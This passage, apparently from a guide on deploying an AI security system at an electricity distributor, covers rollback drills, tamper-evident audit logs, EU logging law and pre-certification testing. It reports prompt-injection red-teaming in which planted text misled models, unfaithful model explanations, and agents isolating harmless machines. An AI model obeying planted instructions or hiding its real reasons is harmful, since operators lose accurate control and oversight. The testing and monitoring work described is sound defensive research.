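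The approved rules may be missing or damaged. At Cloudflare, a company that filters and relays traffic for websites, systems now fall back on the last configuration known to work. If there is none, each system either lets traffic through ("fails open") or blocks it ("fails closed"), depending on which does less harm. The distributor would probably want the link between its control room and the grid to fail open, because staff need to see and operate the equipment. Remote logins to substations from outside the company should fail closed, with a telephone procedure for repair crews.

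The fallback also should not undergo maintenance while it is in use. In OpPic, a simpler alternate component takes over before the main one restarts, and Finner and colleagues would postpone restarting the alternate while the user depends on it. By the same reasoning, the distributor should not update its firewall rules or restart its logging servers while the AI system is halted, unless an attack forces it to.

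### Rollback, and when to withdraw authority

Kang and colleagues require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action. For each high-impact action, they require a documented fallback that carries as little risk as possible. The playbook has to set out:

- the conditions that must hold before and after the rollback;
- the other systems involved and the order in which to restore them;
- the privileges that staff need;
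- how to verify that the restoration worked.

The order in which operators undo automated actions matters. If the system has suspended an administrator's account and isolated a server that only that administrator can restart, reconnecting the server before restoring the account achieves nothing.

Kang and colleagues measure recovery completion time from the start of the rollback until the system is back in a safe state. An action counts as reversible only if a recent rehearsal has shown that it can be undone. If a rehearsal fails, or recovery exceeds its time limit, the system loses its authority to act automatically until it passes a new test.

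This strict rule can slow the response to an attack. An organisation that withdraws all automatic authority after one bad rehearsal goes back to approving every action, and actions then wait in a queue, even if an intruder arrives that week. The distributor should normally withdraw authority only for the action that failed. If restoring the billing server takes too long, the system loses its emergency power to isolate that server but can still isolate office computers.

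Rollback can also restore the intruder's access. A released computer still contains whatever the intruder installed, and a reinstated account still has the stolen password. Recovery completion time is measured only from when someone begins the rollback, so an organisation can meet its target and still take far too long to act. An outage at Cloudflare shows how long the delay before a rollback can be.

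### Cloudflare's 25 minutes

In early December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. According to its post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), staff began gradually rolling out a change that raised the amount of each web request its firewall could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte.

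An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so on 5 December Cloudflare staff turned it off with a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. They had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule, and doing so triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The command went through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. Websites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served returned error messages instead of pages.

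| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since the change |
|---|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change starts to take effect | 0 |
| 08:48 | It reaches the whole network | 1 |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident | 3 |
| 09:11 | Staff reverse the change | 24 |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal | 25 |

This case is relevant because a protective measure disrupted legitimate activity and staff had to undo it. However, people made the change, not an AI system, and it was not a containment action. The rollback took one minute. Most of the outage was the 21 minutes between the alert and the decision to reverse the change, although Cloudflare writes that it identified the problem soon after making the change. A drill that measured only recovery completion time would have recorded an excellent result despite this delay.

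Staff followed an established procedure when they used the kill switch, a tool built for safety, and it caused the failure. A halt mechanism's success on some kinds of action is weak evidence that it will work on another kind. The distributor needs to test its own halt mechanism while the system is partway through each type of action in the envelope, including the rare ones.

Cloudflare already knew that sending changes everywhere at once was dangerous from an outage on 18 November that lasted about two hours and ten minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). It had not finished the resulting improvements when the second outage happened. It has since moved most configuration changes to a gradual process that monitors the network's health and automatically reverses harmful changes. The distributor should ask its vendor to release new detection rules in the same way, starting with a few dozen computers.

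Cloudflare also protects its infrastructure with its own products, so a large enough outage could leave its engineers without the tools they need to repair it. It has built backup access for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using such emergency routes. Previously, only a handful of people could use them.

### Self-healing under repeated attack

Software can sometimes repair a system within seconds if it doesn't diagnose the problem first. Gijsen and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested this approach in a 2026 evaluation. Their software protects applications that run in containers, which are self-contained packages that a computer can discard and start afresh. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing containers, regularly checks whether each one responds and restarts any that does not. TNO's software places a small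 guard program beside each container. When the guard detects signs of an attack, it withholds the response to this check, and Kubernetes replaces the container with a clean copy.

The design imitates the innate immune system, which reacts quickly without identifying exactly what it is fighting. Finner and colleagues set out the principles behind it, including that a response should be proportionate to the risk and that a system should periodically return to a state its maker has declared secure. Slower processes, such as a security operations centre or AI-based analysis, correspond to the adaptive immune system and can change the fast rules. Gijsen and colleagues prefer to confine AI to that slower layer. In their experiment, the guard followed one fixed rule, which was to restart the container when a break-in or a theft of credentials was followed by malicious code.

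The researchers attacked a deliberately vulnerable web application in two ways. Both attacks began with password guessing. One then inserted malicious database commands, and the other inserted operating system commands. The researchers did ten runs of each, and every run had two cycles of attack and repair.

| Average time (± standard deviation) | Database commands | Operating-system commands |
|---|---|---|
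| Detection | 3.2 ± 1.1 seconds | 3.8 ± 0.9 seconds |
| Restart from a clean copy | 9.1 ± 1.7 seconds | 9.6 ± 1.8 seconds |

Every attack succeeded at first, and every restart removed the malicious code. Detection and restart together took about 13 seconds, far less than any human review. But the researchers wrote the attack scripts by hand instead of using the AI attacker they had planned, so the results show how the software handles repeated attacks, not how it handles an attacker that adapts.

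They then used a mathematical model to test whether a website could stay available under constant attack. The model had four copies of the web server, and the target was to keep an average of at least three running and uninfected. The attacker took a minute, ten minutes or an hour to infect a server, and the infection then spread to the others within 15 seconds or five minutes. The researchers varied how often the guard scanned for infection. When the attacker took ten minutes to infect a server and the infection spread within 15 seconds, scanning every 18 seconds was enough to meet the target. The fastest attack required a scan about every three seconds.

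Gijsen and colleagues conclude that 75% is feasible in every scenario they modelled. That seems optimistic for the fastest attack, because their scanning interval includes detection time, and detection alone averaged 3.2 to 3.8 seconds in the experiments. The experiments also did not include four copies of the server, so nobody has yet checked the model's availability figures against a running system.

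Two unplanned failures may be more useful to a buyer. The guard ignored any repeat of an attack technique for 60 seconds after detecting it, a setting meant to prevent overreaction. Kubernetes also treats a container that keeps restarting as faulty, so after five restarts it began to delay further ones. An attacker who kept trying could therefore weaken the defence without defeating it. Shortening the 60 seconds would make overreaction more likely, and the researchers doubt that any single setting would suit every application.

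The restarts also left the original vulnerability open, so the contest could continue indefinitely. Someone still has to fix the vulnerability, and to do that they need a copy of the relevant records from before each restart.

The distributor could use this method for its public website, where identical servers can replace one another. It is much less suitable for the billing database because a restart could interrupt transactions and a clean copy would lack the latest payments.

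### A drill schedule for the distributor

The distributor has to set pass marks for override latency and for recovery time, which runs from the reversal until people can work again. Their total should be well under the longest outage the company can tolerate. Isolation of the billing server lasts at most an hour, so 10 minutes for the override and 30 for recovery leave 20 in reserve. The marks below are illustrative, like the limits in the envelope.

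| Drill | How often | Override latency | Recovery time | If the distributor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse one false isolation or suspension on test equipment, unannounced | Weekly on each of three daily shifts | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | The system needs approval for that action |
| Review 60 simulated actions, ten of them planted mistakes | Quarterly, alternating day and night | 2.5 hours, with eight mistakes found | 5 minutes per action | The cap on simultaneous isolations falls |
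| Isolate and restore a copy of the billing server | Quarterly | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | The system loses its emergency power over that server |
| Halt the system through each channel, with the other switched off | Monthly | 2 minutes | Minimum protective state running within 2 minutes | All automatic containment stops |
| Reverse containment without the console or normal logins | Twice a year | 30 minutes | 1 hour | The system needs approval to suspend accounts |

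Cloudflare's response would have failed the billing-server drill, because staff took 24 minutes to reverse the change, but it would have passed on recovery time with 29 minutes to spare. The two-minute limit for halting the system is tight because the system could take another 12 actions in that time during an attack. Failing the halt drill has the widest consequence because the distributor has no good reason to let the system act alone if nobody can stop it.

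For the weekly drills and the simulated burst, the distributor can follow Kang and colleagues' default and require 95% of overrides to meet the target, so that the system does not lose its authority because of one slow analyst. If a technical rollback fails, the system should lose its authority at once, because the rollback would probably fail in a real incident too.

The distributor would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 95%. At three drills a week, this would take about 20 weeks, but showing the same for the night shift alone would take more than a year. The quarterly and half-yearly drills are too infrequent for this kind of estimate, so the distributor should require a pass every time.

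Finding eight of the ten planted mistakes is demanding, since the analysts in Bono's email trial corrected fewer than half of the AI agent's false alarms. If the distributor's own staff do no better, later review is a weaker safeguard than the envelope was designed for, and shorter expiry times or lower caps would have to compensate.

A real intrusion might begin during a drill, and staff might dismiss the alerts as part of the exercise. At least one analyst should therefore stay out of each drill and watch the live network. Staff should first test any new halt or rollback procedure on a copy of the system, at a quiet hour, with someone standing by who can restore it by hand.

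## Building the audit trail

The distributor can calculate override latency and recovery time only if it records when each action began and when somebody reversed it. An investigator who wants to know why the system isolated the billing clerk's computer, and who allowed it to, needs much more than these times.

Ordinary security logs record only part of what an audit trail needs. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to keep logs that show which identity carried out an operation. For the clerk's computer, that identity would be the security system's own account, so the log would not identify any person.

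### The record of one isolation

Kang and colleagues want the trail to record which versions of the model, prompt, policy, plug-ins and playbook produced each command. The table adapts their list to the clerk's computer and adds the command's result and the person who authorised the action envelope.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input alert | Alert 8841, with the original records of the login from an unfamiliar laptop, the shared folder and the unknown program |
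| Context | Registered office workstation; no approved change under way; change calendar last updated at 19:40 |
| Model | Build number and fingerprint of the model; randomness setting |
| Prompt | Template version 17 and the full text the model received |
| Policy | Action envelope, version 12 |
| Playbook | Stolen account, version 5 |
| Score | 0.94, against a threshold of 0.90 |
| Options considered | Ask the user to log in again; suspend the account; isolate the computer |
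| Command | Isolate for four hours, sent at 20:14:07 |
| Result | Computer confirmed its isolation at 20:14:33 |
| Override | None; an analyst renewed the isolation at 23:50 |
| Authority | The accountable executive, who approved version 12 on 3 March |

The context needs its own timestamp, because "no approved change" means little if the change calendar stopped updating two days earlier. A stale calendar could cause the same mistake as the unrecorded data migration.

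A version name alone doesn't reliably identify the model, because a provider that runs the model in its own cloud can alter it without changing the name. A build number or a digital fingerprint of the model file is more reliable. The randomness setting also belongs in the record, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

The command and the result need separate entries because a command may take effect late or never, for instance if the target laptop is switched off. The override entry should read "none" when nobody intervened, since a blank could also mean the software failed to record an override.

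The system also makes a decision when it dismisses an alert. A missed attack produces no command, so a trail that covers only containment actions would not record it. The distributor should keep the items from the input alert to the score for every alert the system dismisses.

An audit trail has to keep the original event records alongside the model's account of them. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes the Logging Reference Architecture, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA released in August 2026. CISA treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events, and wants agencies to preserve the link between the outputs and those records so that others can review, reproduce and challenge a result. If the model summarises a login as "suspicious foreign access", a reviewer needs the login record to check whether it came from abroad.

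### What the law requires

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after sale and in use. The article prescribes the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification. It does not mention prompts, rejected options or the person who authorised an action, and it does not require tamper evidence.

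Two other articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

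None of these articles applies to the distributor's alert-only system or the version that isolates office computers, but they might apply to the version that can block grid commands.

The NIS2 Directive applies to the distributor regardless of how the AI Act classifies its software. Article 21 requires risk-management measures that include incident handling, but it doesn't specify which events to log or how long to keep the logs. Under Article 23, the distributor must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must cover the likely root cause, which is hard to establish without logs. National laws that implement the directive can add more specific duties.

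The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 is much more detailed. Its annex lists events that logs should include where appropriate, such as the use of administrator accounts, changes to critical configuration files, records from security tools and the stopping or pausing of a log. Organisations must back up their logs, protect them from unauthorised changes and keep them for a period they set in advance. The regulation covers cloud providers, data centres, managed security firms and certain other digital businesses, but not electricity distributors. The firm that watches the distributor's network at night therefore has a more specific logging duty than the distributor.

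Providers do not yet have a finished European standard for AI logging. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, comes from CEN, the European standards committee. It went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it in May 2027. It relies on a more technical international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026.

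CEN's draft improves on the text of Article 12 in some respects. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so an isolation order that is never confirmed would count. Where harm could be irreversible, providers would have to ensure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take longer than six months.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system worked like the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing whether the distributor's envelope allowed the isolation, because the envelope is the customer's document, not the provider's. No EU rule requires all twelve items in the table for an office-security system, so the distributor has to write them into the purchase contract.

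### A chain of three entries

An intruder might edit the log to hide a break-in, or an employee to hide a mistake. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such edits, though it does not prevent them.

The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and different data should give a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

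$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, the bars mean that the software joins the two, and $H$ is the hash function.

A toy version of the chain computes each fingerprint by adding the previous fingerprint to the number of the isolated computer, multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits. The first calculation uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

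| Entry | Computer isolated | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 37 × (0 + 412) = 15,244 | 244 |
| 2 | 905 | 37 × (244 + 905) = 42,513 | 513 |
| 3 | 138 | 37 × (513 + 138) = 24,087 | 087 |

Suppose computer 905 is the billing server, and an employee wants to hide that the system isolated it. The employee changes 905 to 906, the number of a spare workstation. Anyone who repeats the calculation for entry 2 now gets 550 instead of the recorded 513.

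The employee could replace 513 with 550, but then entry 3 gives 37 × (550 + 138) = 25,456, whose last three digits are 456 instead of the recorded 087. Deleting entry 2 also fails, because entry 3 then gives 134. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every later fingerprint, including the last one. Anyone who kept a copy of the original last fingerprint, 087, can still detect the change.

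Without such a copy, someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and rewrite the log from that point on, and the chain will still look intact. They can also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain.

The toy function is easy to cheat, since computer 1905 gives the same fingerprint as computer 905. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte fingerprint and is designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

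Haber and Stornetta introduced this kind of linking in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted to prove when a document existed without trusting the service that stamped it. If each certificate depends on earlier ones, even the service cannot easily insert a backdated document.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect a log on a machine that an intruder later takes over. The logging software seals each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it with a one-way function and erases the old one. A separate trusted machine keeps the starting key and can use it to check every entry. An intruder who takes over the logging machine at nine o'clock finds only the current key, so they cannot forge the entries from eight o'clock. They can still write false entries from nine o'clock onwards.

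### Finding one entry among a million

A verifier checking one entry against the last fingerprint in a plain chain has to recalculate every fingerprint from that entry onward. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle described in *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1987), avoids this.

If there are four entries, A, B, C and D, the software calculates a fingerprint for each. It combines the fingerprints of A and B into one and those of C and D into another, then combines these two into a single fingerprint called the root.

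To prove that C is in the log, the distributor hands over C, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. A regulator who already holds the root calculates C's fingerprint, combines it with D's, combines the result with the combined fingerprint of A and B, and checks whether the final fingerprint matches the root. The regulator never sees A, B or D.

This proof needs two fingerprints for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of a million entries therefore takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach extended the idea in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) so that the keeper of a log can also prove that today's version contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. In their example of a log with 80 million events, a proof took 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a classic hash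 chain.

The distributor's 120 actions a day add up to 43,800 a year, and an ordinary computer can recalculate a chain of that length almost instantly. A tree is more useful for the millions of raw events a day behind the decisions, or when the company wants to show an outsider one record without revealing the rest.

### Witnesses and one-way channels

Both structures depend on a witness outside the distributor, such as an auditor, an insurer or a time-stamping service, holding a copy of the latest fingerprint. Surety, the company that Haber and Stornetta founded, printed a weekly fingerprint among the notices in *The New York Times*. A provider is a poor choice as sole witness because the log may contain evidence against it.

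A single witness might also collude with the log's keeper. Two witnesses help only if they compare what they receive, because otherwise a dishonest distributor could show one version of the log to the regulator and another to the insurer.

If the distributor sends a fingerprint once an hour, somebody could rewrite everything recorded since the last one. All 60 actions in the worked attack take place within ten minutes, so they could easily fall between two fingerprints. There is little reason to wait, because sending a fingerprint after every action would add up to less than four kilobytes on an ordinary day.

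A fingerprint can show that an entry was altered but cannot restore the original, so the distributor also needs a copy that the intruder cannot reach. Kang and colleagues want a vault that the AI system cannot rewrite. For high-impact systems, they recommend a one-way channel such as a data diode, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. The security system can send records into the vault, but an intruder who takes over the system cannot use that connection to change them.

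The vault cannot send back a receipt either, so by default neither side detects when a record is lost on the way. The sender should number its entries and send a regular signal even when there is nothing to record, and the vault should raise an alarm if a number or signal is missing. A diode also does not protect against a dishonest administrator who can log in to the vault itself, so the fingerprints still need to go to a witness.

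### False and missing entries

Cryptography protects an entry only from the moment the software writes it. If an intruder has taken over the clerk's computer and makes it report a program that never ran, the chain will preserve the false report. An intact chain also cannot prove that the system recorded everything it did. If entry 41 is missing, the numbering shows a gap, but an action that never received a number leaves no gap to find.

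The distributor can best check for both problems by comparing the trail with records from network switches, the login service and the isolated computers. If the computers recorded 63 isolations and the trail contains 60, three are missing from the trail. This check is weaker when the same vendor's software produces both sets of records, because one fault could affect both. It also requires accurate clocks, so Vought requires agencies to synchronise theirs to a traceable time source.

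Kang and colleagues measure evidence completeness as the fraction of required items that are available when an incident occurs, with a default pass mark of 0.95. The distributor's 120 daily actions require 12 items each, or 1,440 in total, so it could lose 72 items and still pass. Those 72 could be the entire records of six actions, and those could be the six that went wrong.

An average is therefore too weak a test. The distributor should also require a complete record for every action on a server, and treat any record that lacks a command, a result or an authority as a failure. It should take the total number of actions from the second source, because a fraction based only on the actions in the trail leaves out any that were never recorded.

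### The model's written reasons

A language model that recommends isolating a computer can also write an explanation. The distributor should keep that explanation because an analyst may have relied on it, but it does not prove what caused the recommendation. The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may omit the input that determined the recommendation.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, rearranged so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Later models write much longer reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming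 harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Replaying a decision gives better evidence of why the model made it than the model's own explanation does. Suppose the model wrote that it isolated a clerk's computer because of an unknown program. An engineer can run the same model 20 times on the original input and 20 times with every mention of the program removed. If it chooses isolation 19 times with the program and 18 times without, the program probably had little effect on the decision, even though the model gave it as the reason.

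Such a test is possible only if the trail contains the full prompt, the settings and the exact model version, and the provider can still run that version. Providers retire old models, so the contract should specify how long each one will remain available for investigations.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

The record of the clerk's computer shows when the clerk logged in, which folders the account opened and possibly what was in them. A manager could use the same data to monitor the clerk's working habits. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but organisations must collect only what they need and keep it only as long as necessary.

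Deleting personal data from a hash chain normally breaks the chain. To avoid this, the distributor can encrypt the personal data, store it separately and put only its hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the distributor destroys the encryption key, which makes the data unreadable without changing the chain.

The software should add a long random value to the details before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value when it deletes the key. Otherwise someone could calculate the fingerprint of every employee's name and see which one matches. Once the key is gone, the company cannot use the details in its own defence either, so it needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

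The trail could also help an attacker provoke false actions or avoid containment, because it contains the alert thresholds, the caps and the list of assets that the system may not touch. It may also contain passwords that staff typed into commands. Analysts should therefore have access to current cases but not to the whole archive. At Vought's highest maturity level, agencies grant access to logs only when someone needs it and require two approvals before retiring logs.

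Providers also have secrets to protect, and may refuse to give customers their full prompts. As a compromise, the provider can keep the prompt private and give the distributor a fingerprint of it at the time of each action. Any text the provider produces in a dispute must match that fingerprint, so it cannot substitute a better one. The contract would still need to require the provider to produce the text.

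Storing the decisions costs very little. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, 120 records a day take up about 2.2 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Storing the raw events is more expensive. At the rate in Canale's simulated network, 6,000 people would produce 12.7 million events a day, or about 4.6 terabytes a year if each event takes one kilobyte. Keeping that much data instantly searchable costs far more than archiving it.

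The distributor could keep every decision record and the raw events behind it for several years, if data-protection law allows. It could keep the other events for one year, since they may contain the only traces of an attack that the system missed. It should also store the original events outside its analysis software. Help Net Security reports that CISA warns an analysis platform can weaken the evidence if the platform's processed version becomes the only lasting copy.

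### How well organisations keep logs

The best evidence on compliance comes from the US government and concerns ordinary security logs, which are simpler than the trail described here. In 2021, after intruders got into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, the White House budget office ordered agencies to reach the top of four logging tiers by August 2023. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, found that three of 23 agencies had done so. Three more were at the basic tier, and 17 were at the lowest, "not effective", which meant they had not fully met even the most critical requirements. Agencies blamed technical difficulties and a lack of staff, among other things.

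GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging rules, and all 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026. GAO keeps a recommendation open until an agency supplies enough evidence to close it, so the agencies may have made some progress. Vought credits the 2021 rules with improving basic capabilities.

Vought nevertheless withdrew those rules on 22 May 2026, saying that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies needed new AI tools just to make sense of what they had collected. The old rules generally required agencies to keep logs readily accessible for 12 months and then archived for another 18. The new rules require logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

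The new memorandum is not entirely consistent. Its baseline is six months of searchable logs, but its maturity model requires only three months at level 3, the highest level for which agencies have a deadline. An agency can also reach level 3 with logs from 90% of its equipment, which at the distributor would leave 600 computers uncovered. Regular hashing of logs first appears at level 3. Agencies have 320 days from the release of CISA's architecture to reach that level, which puts the deadline in mid-2027, so it is too early to judge whether the lighter rules work better.

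Large organisations with a fixed deadline and an outside auditor mostly failed to keep ordinary logs to the required standard, partly because the standard demanded so much. The distributor has a better chance because it needs to record only twelve items per action, but it should not assume that its software records them correctly. To find faults before an investigator needs the record, it can pick one automated isolation at random each month and give the trail to somebody who was not on shift. That person should be able to work out within an hour what the system did, on what evidence and under whose authority.

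## Testing the system before certification

The distributor's monthly checks of its audit trail begin only once the system is in service, so the company needs earlier evidence of how the system is likely to behave. Kang and colleagues require two tests before the system can act automatically. In the first, an independent red team plays the attacker. In the second, called a shadow trial, the system runs on live data without power to act. Both tests must cover the conditions in the action envelope.

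*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) distinguishes controls from tests. An assessor can inspect a control, such as a documented override procedure, but has to run a test to see what the system does. The paper's robustness tests include extreme loads, changing data, deliberate faults and red teaming. The distributor should start with recordings, which can't hurt anyone, and let the system touch real machines only after it has passed the safer tests. These tests estimate how many mistakes to expect from the system, and recovery drills establish whether staff can undo them.

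### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, testers feed the system the records of an old incident in their original order and compare its verdicts with what investigators later established. Replay is inexpensive and repeatable. The distributor can also replay days when legitimate work caused unusual activity, such as the weekend of its last billing migration.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a test that replayed four days of recorded activity through a working monitoring product. AI agents received 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 from an attack, and had to decide what else to look up. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and every one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest, a single pass with at most three searches, did best. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so current products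 may do much better.

A recorded attack cannot react to the system. If the system decides to isolate the clerk's computer at 20:14, the recorded intruder still carries on at 20:15, so the test doesn't show whether isolation would have worked. The archive also contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Published incidents may have been in a model's training data, which is a good reason to use the company's private records.

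### Running alongside the analysts

During a shadow trial, the system records what it would have done. The trial is the best source of evidence on false actions because it includes the distributor's unusual but legitimate activity, such as repair crews logging in from unfamiliar places after a storm.

Analysts should judge each case before they see the system's proposal. Otherwise automation bias, which appeared in Bono's email trial, would make analysts and the system seem to agree more often than they do. Analysts also need to examine a sample of the alerts the system dismissed.

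The trial might also include no serious attacks. Because nothing is isolated during the trial, the system keeps receiving evidence that its own action would have cut off. It might therefore propose five actions against one intrusion when it would have taken only one in service.

### Exercises with power to act

In a live exercise, a red team attacks a copy of the network, or a small group of real computers whose users have agreed to take part, and the system can respond. Testers cannot see whether a command takes effect, or what else it breaks, until this stage. In the practice-network tests described earlier, some defensive actions never ran because event queues were full, a problem that no replay would have exposed.

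Testing a model with the power to act can also reveal poor judgement that detection scores miss. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) put four language models in charge of simulated incidents in which an attacker kept advancing from a phishing email towards stolen data. Each model faced 40 episodes of up to 15 steps and could read logs and emails, isolate machines, block domains and reset users. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but all four acted against something harmless in at least 45% of their episodes.

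| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment action | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2, but much of Sonnet's advantage comes from doing nothing in over a third of the episodes. It took at least one wrong action in 72% of the episodes where it acted, compared with 70% for DeepSeek and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. The ranking matters less than the kind of fault, because 40 episodes is a small sample and newer models have replaced all four.

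An exercise should look real to the system. During development, Barnes found that models were less likely to take containment action when the evidence lacked realistic details about its source. An artificial exercise could therefore make a system seem more cautious than it is.

### Attacks on the system itself

For this stage, the red team should know the action envelope, including its thresholds and caps, because a patient intruder could learn them. The team tries to make the system lock out staff, use up its cap on isolations or ignore a real intrusion.

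Barnes also hid instructions in the material the models had to read. Crude orders misled them in at most 7% of episodes, but text written to fit the incident did so in 15% to 25%. Those figures could be too low because they count only actions that name something found only in the planted text. They exclude cases where a planted message leads the model to isolate a real server mentioned elsewhere.

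Testers should report how much time and access each successful attack required. The percentage of attacks that succeeded means little, because it depends on which attacks the testers chose to try. If no attack succeeds in two weeks, the distributor has learned only that the system withstood those testers for two weeks, and a determined intruder may have months.

### Failure of the data sources

Testers should also switch off, delay or corrupt the system's sources of information, first one at a time and then together. Engineers call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they do it in conditions close to live operation. At the distributor, these sources include the change calendar, the login records and the clocks.

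Missing data may be especially dangerous for AI agents. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, one agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. In the cases with no records, the search tool was working but the agent had looked in the wrong place. A broken log feed could produce the same empty result, as could an intruder who stops a computer from sending its logs. To pass a test with missing logs, the system should report that the source is sending no logs and send the alert to an analyst.

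These faults are easy to stage, but testers can inject only the ones they think of. The distributor's list should at least cover every source that its envelope relies on.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the distributor's network carries a million benign sessions and ten malicious ones a day. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% flags 100 of the benign sessions. If it detects 90% of attacks, it also flags nine of the malicious ones. Only nine of the 109 alerts, about 8%, are real attacks, although the detector correctly classifies 99.99% of benign sessions.

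Even if the detector caught all ten attacks, the share of real alerts would rise only to 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0009%, or nine benign sessions in a million. The share is so low because attacks are rare among everything the detector examines, which is known as a low base rate.

Many tests contain a much higher proportion of genuine attacks than any company would see. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested alert triage on one set of 50 genuine and 50 false alerts, and another of five genuine and 30 false. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI agent recognised 97.1% of genuine attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. At those rates, if half of all alerts were genuine, 78% of those the agent passed on would be genuine. If one in a hundred were genuine, the figure would be less than 4%. A vendor's precision figure therefore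 means little unless the vendor also states the proportion of attacks in the test.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a system's true rate of false actions is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials contain no false action is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in 1,000, this chance must be at most 5% when $p$ is 0.001:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

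The distributor needs about 3,000 trials without an error, using the quick rule of dividing three by the rate. At 120 proposed actions a day, a shadow trial would supply them in 25 days. A single false action would raise the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

A system that passes could still take about 44 false actions a year, which is one in 1,000 of its 43,800 annual actions. The test can also reject a good system. One that errs only once in 10,000 actions has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 trials and therefore failing.

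A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a system is reliable. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes a triage agent that correctly classified all six of its test alerts. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as 39%. If the red team stages 20 intrusions and the system contains them all, the distributor can claim only, at the same confidence level, that the system contains at least 86% of such intrusions.

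Testers must also keep a separate count for each kind of action. If only three of the 3,000 proposals concern the billing server, the test provides hardly any evidence about actions on that server.

### Repeated conditions and adversaries

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, so that each one gives new information, but real security data is repetitive. For example, the same backup runs every night, and the same engineer connects from the same hotel.

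If the 3,000 actions come from 150 situations that each occur 20 times, and the system always responds to a given situation in the same way, the distributor has only 150 independent trials. Finding no false actions then shows only that the false-action rate is below about 2%, so there could be nearly 900 false actions a year instead of 44. A 25-day trial can also miss whole categories of situations, such as the annual migration or a winter storm.

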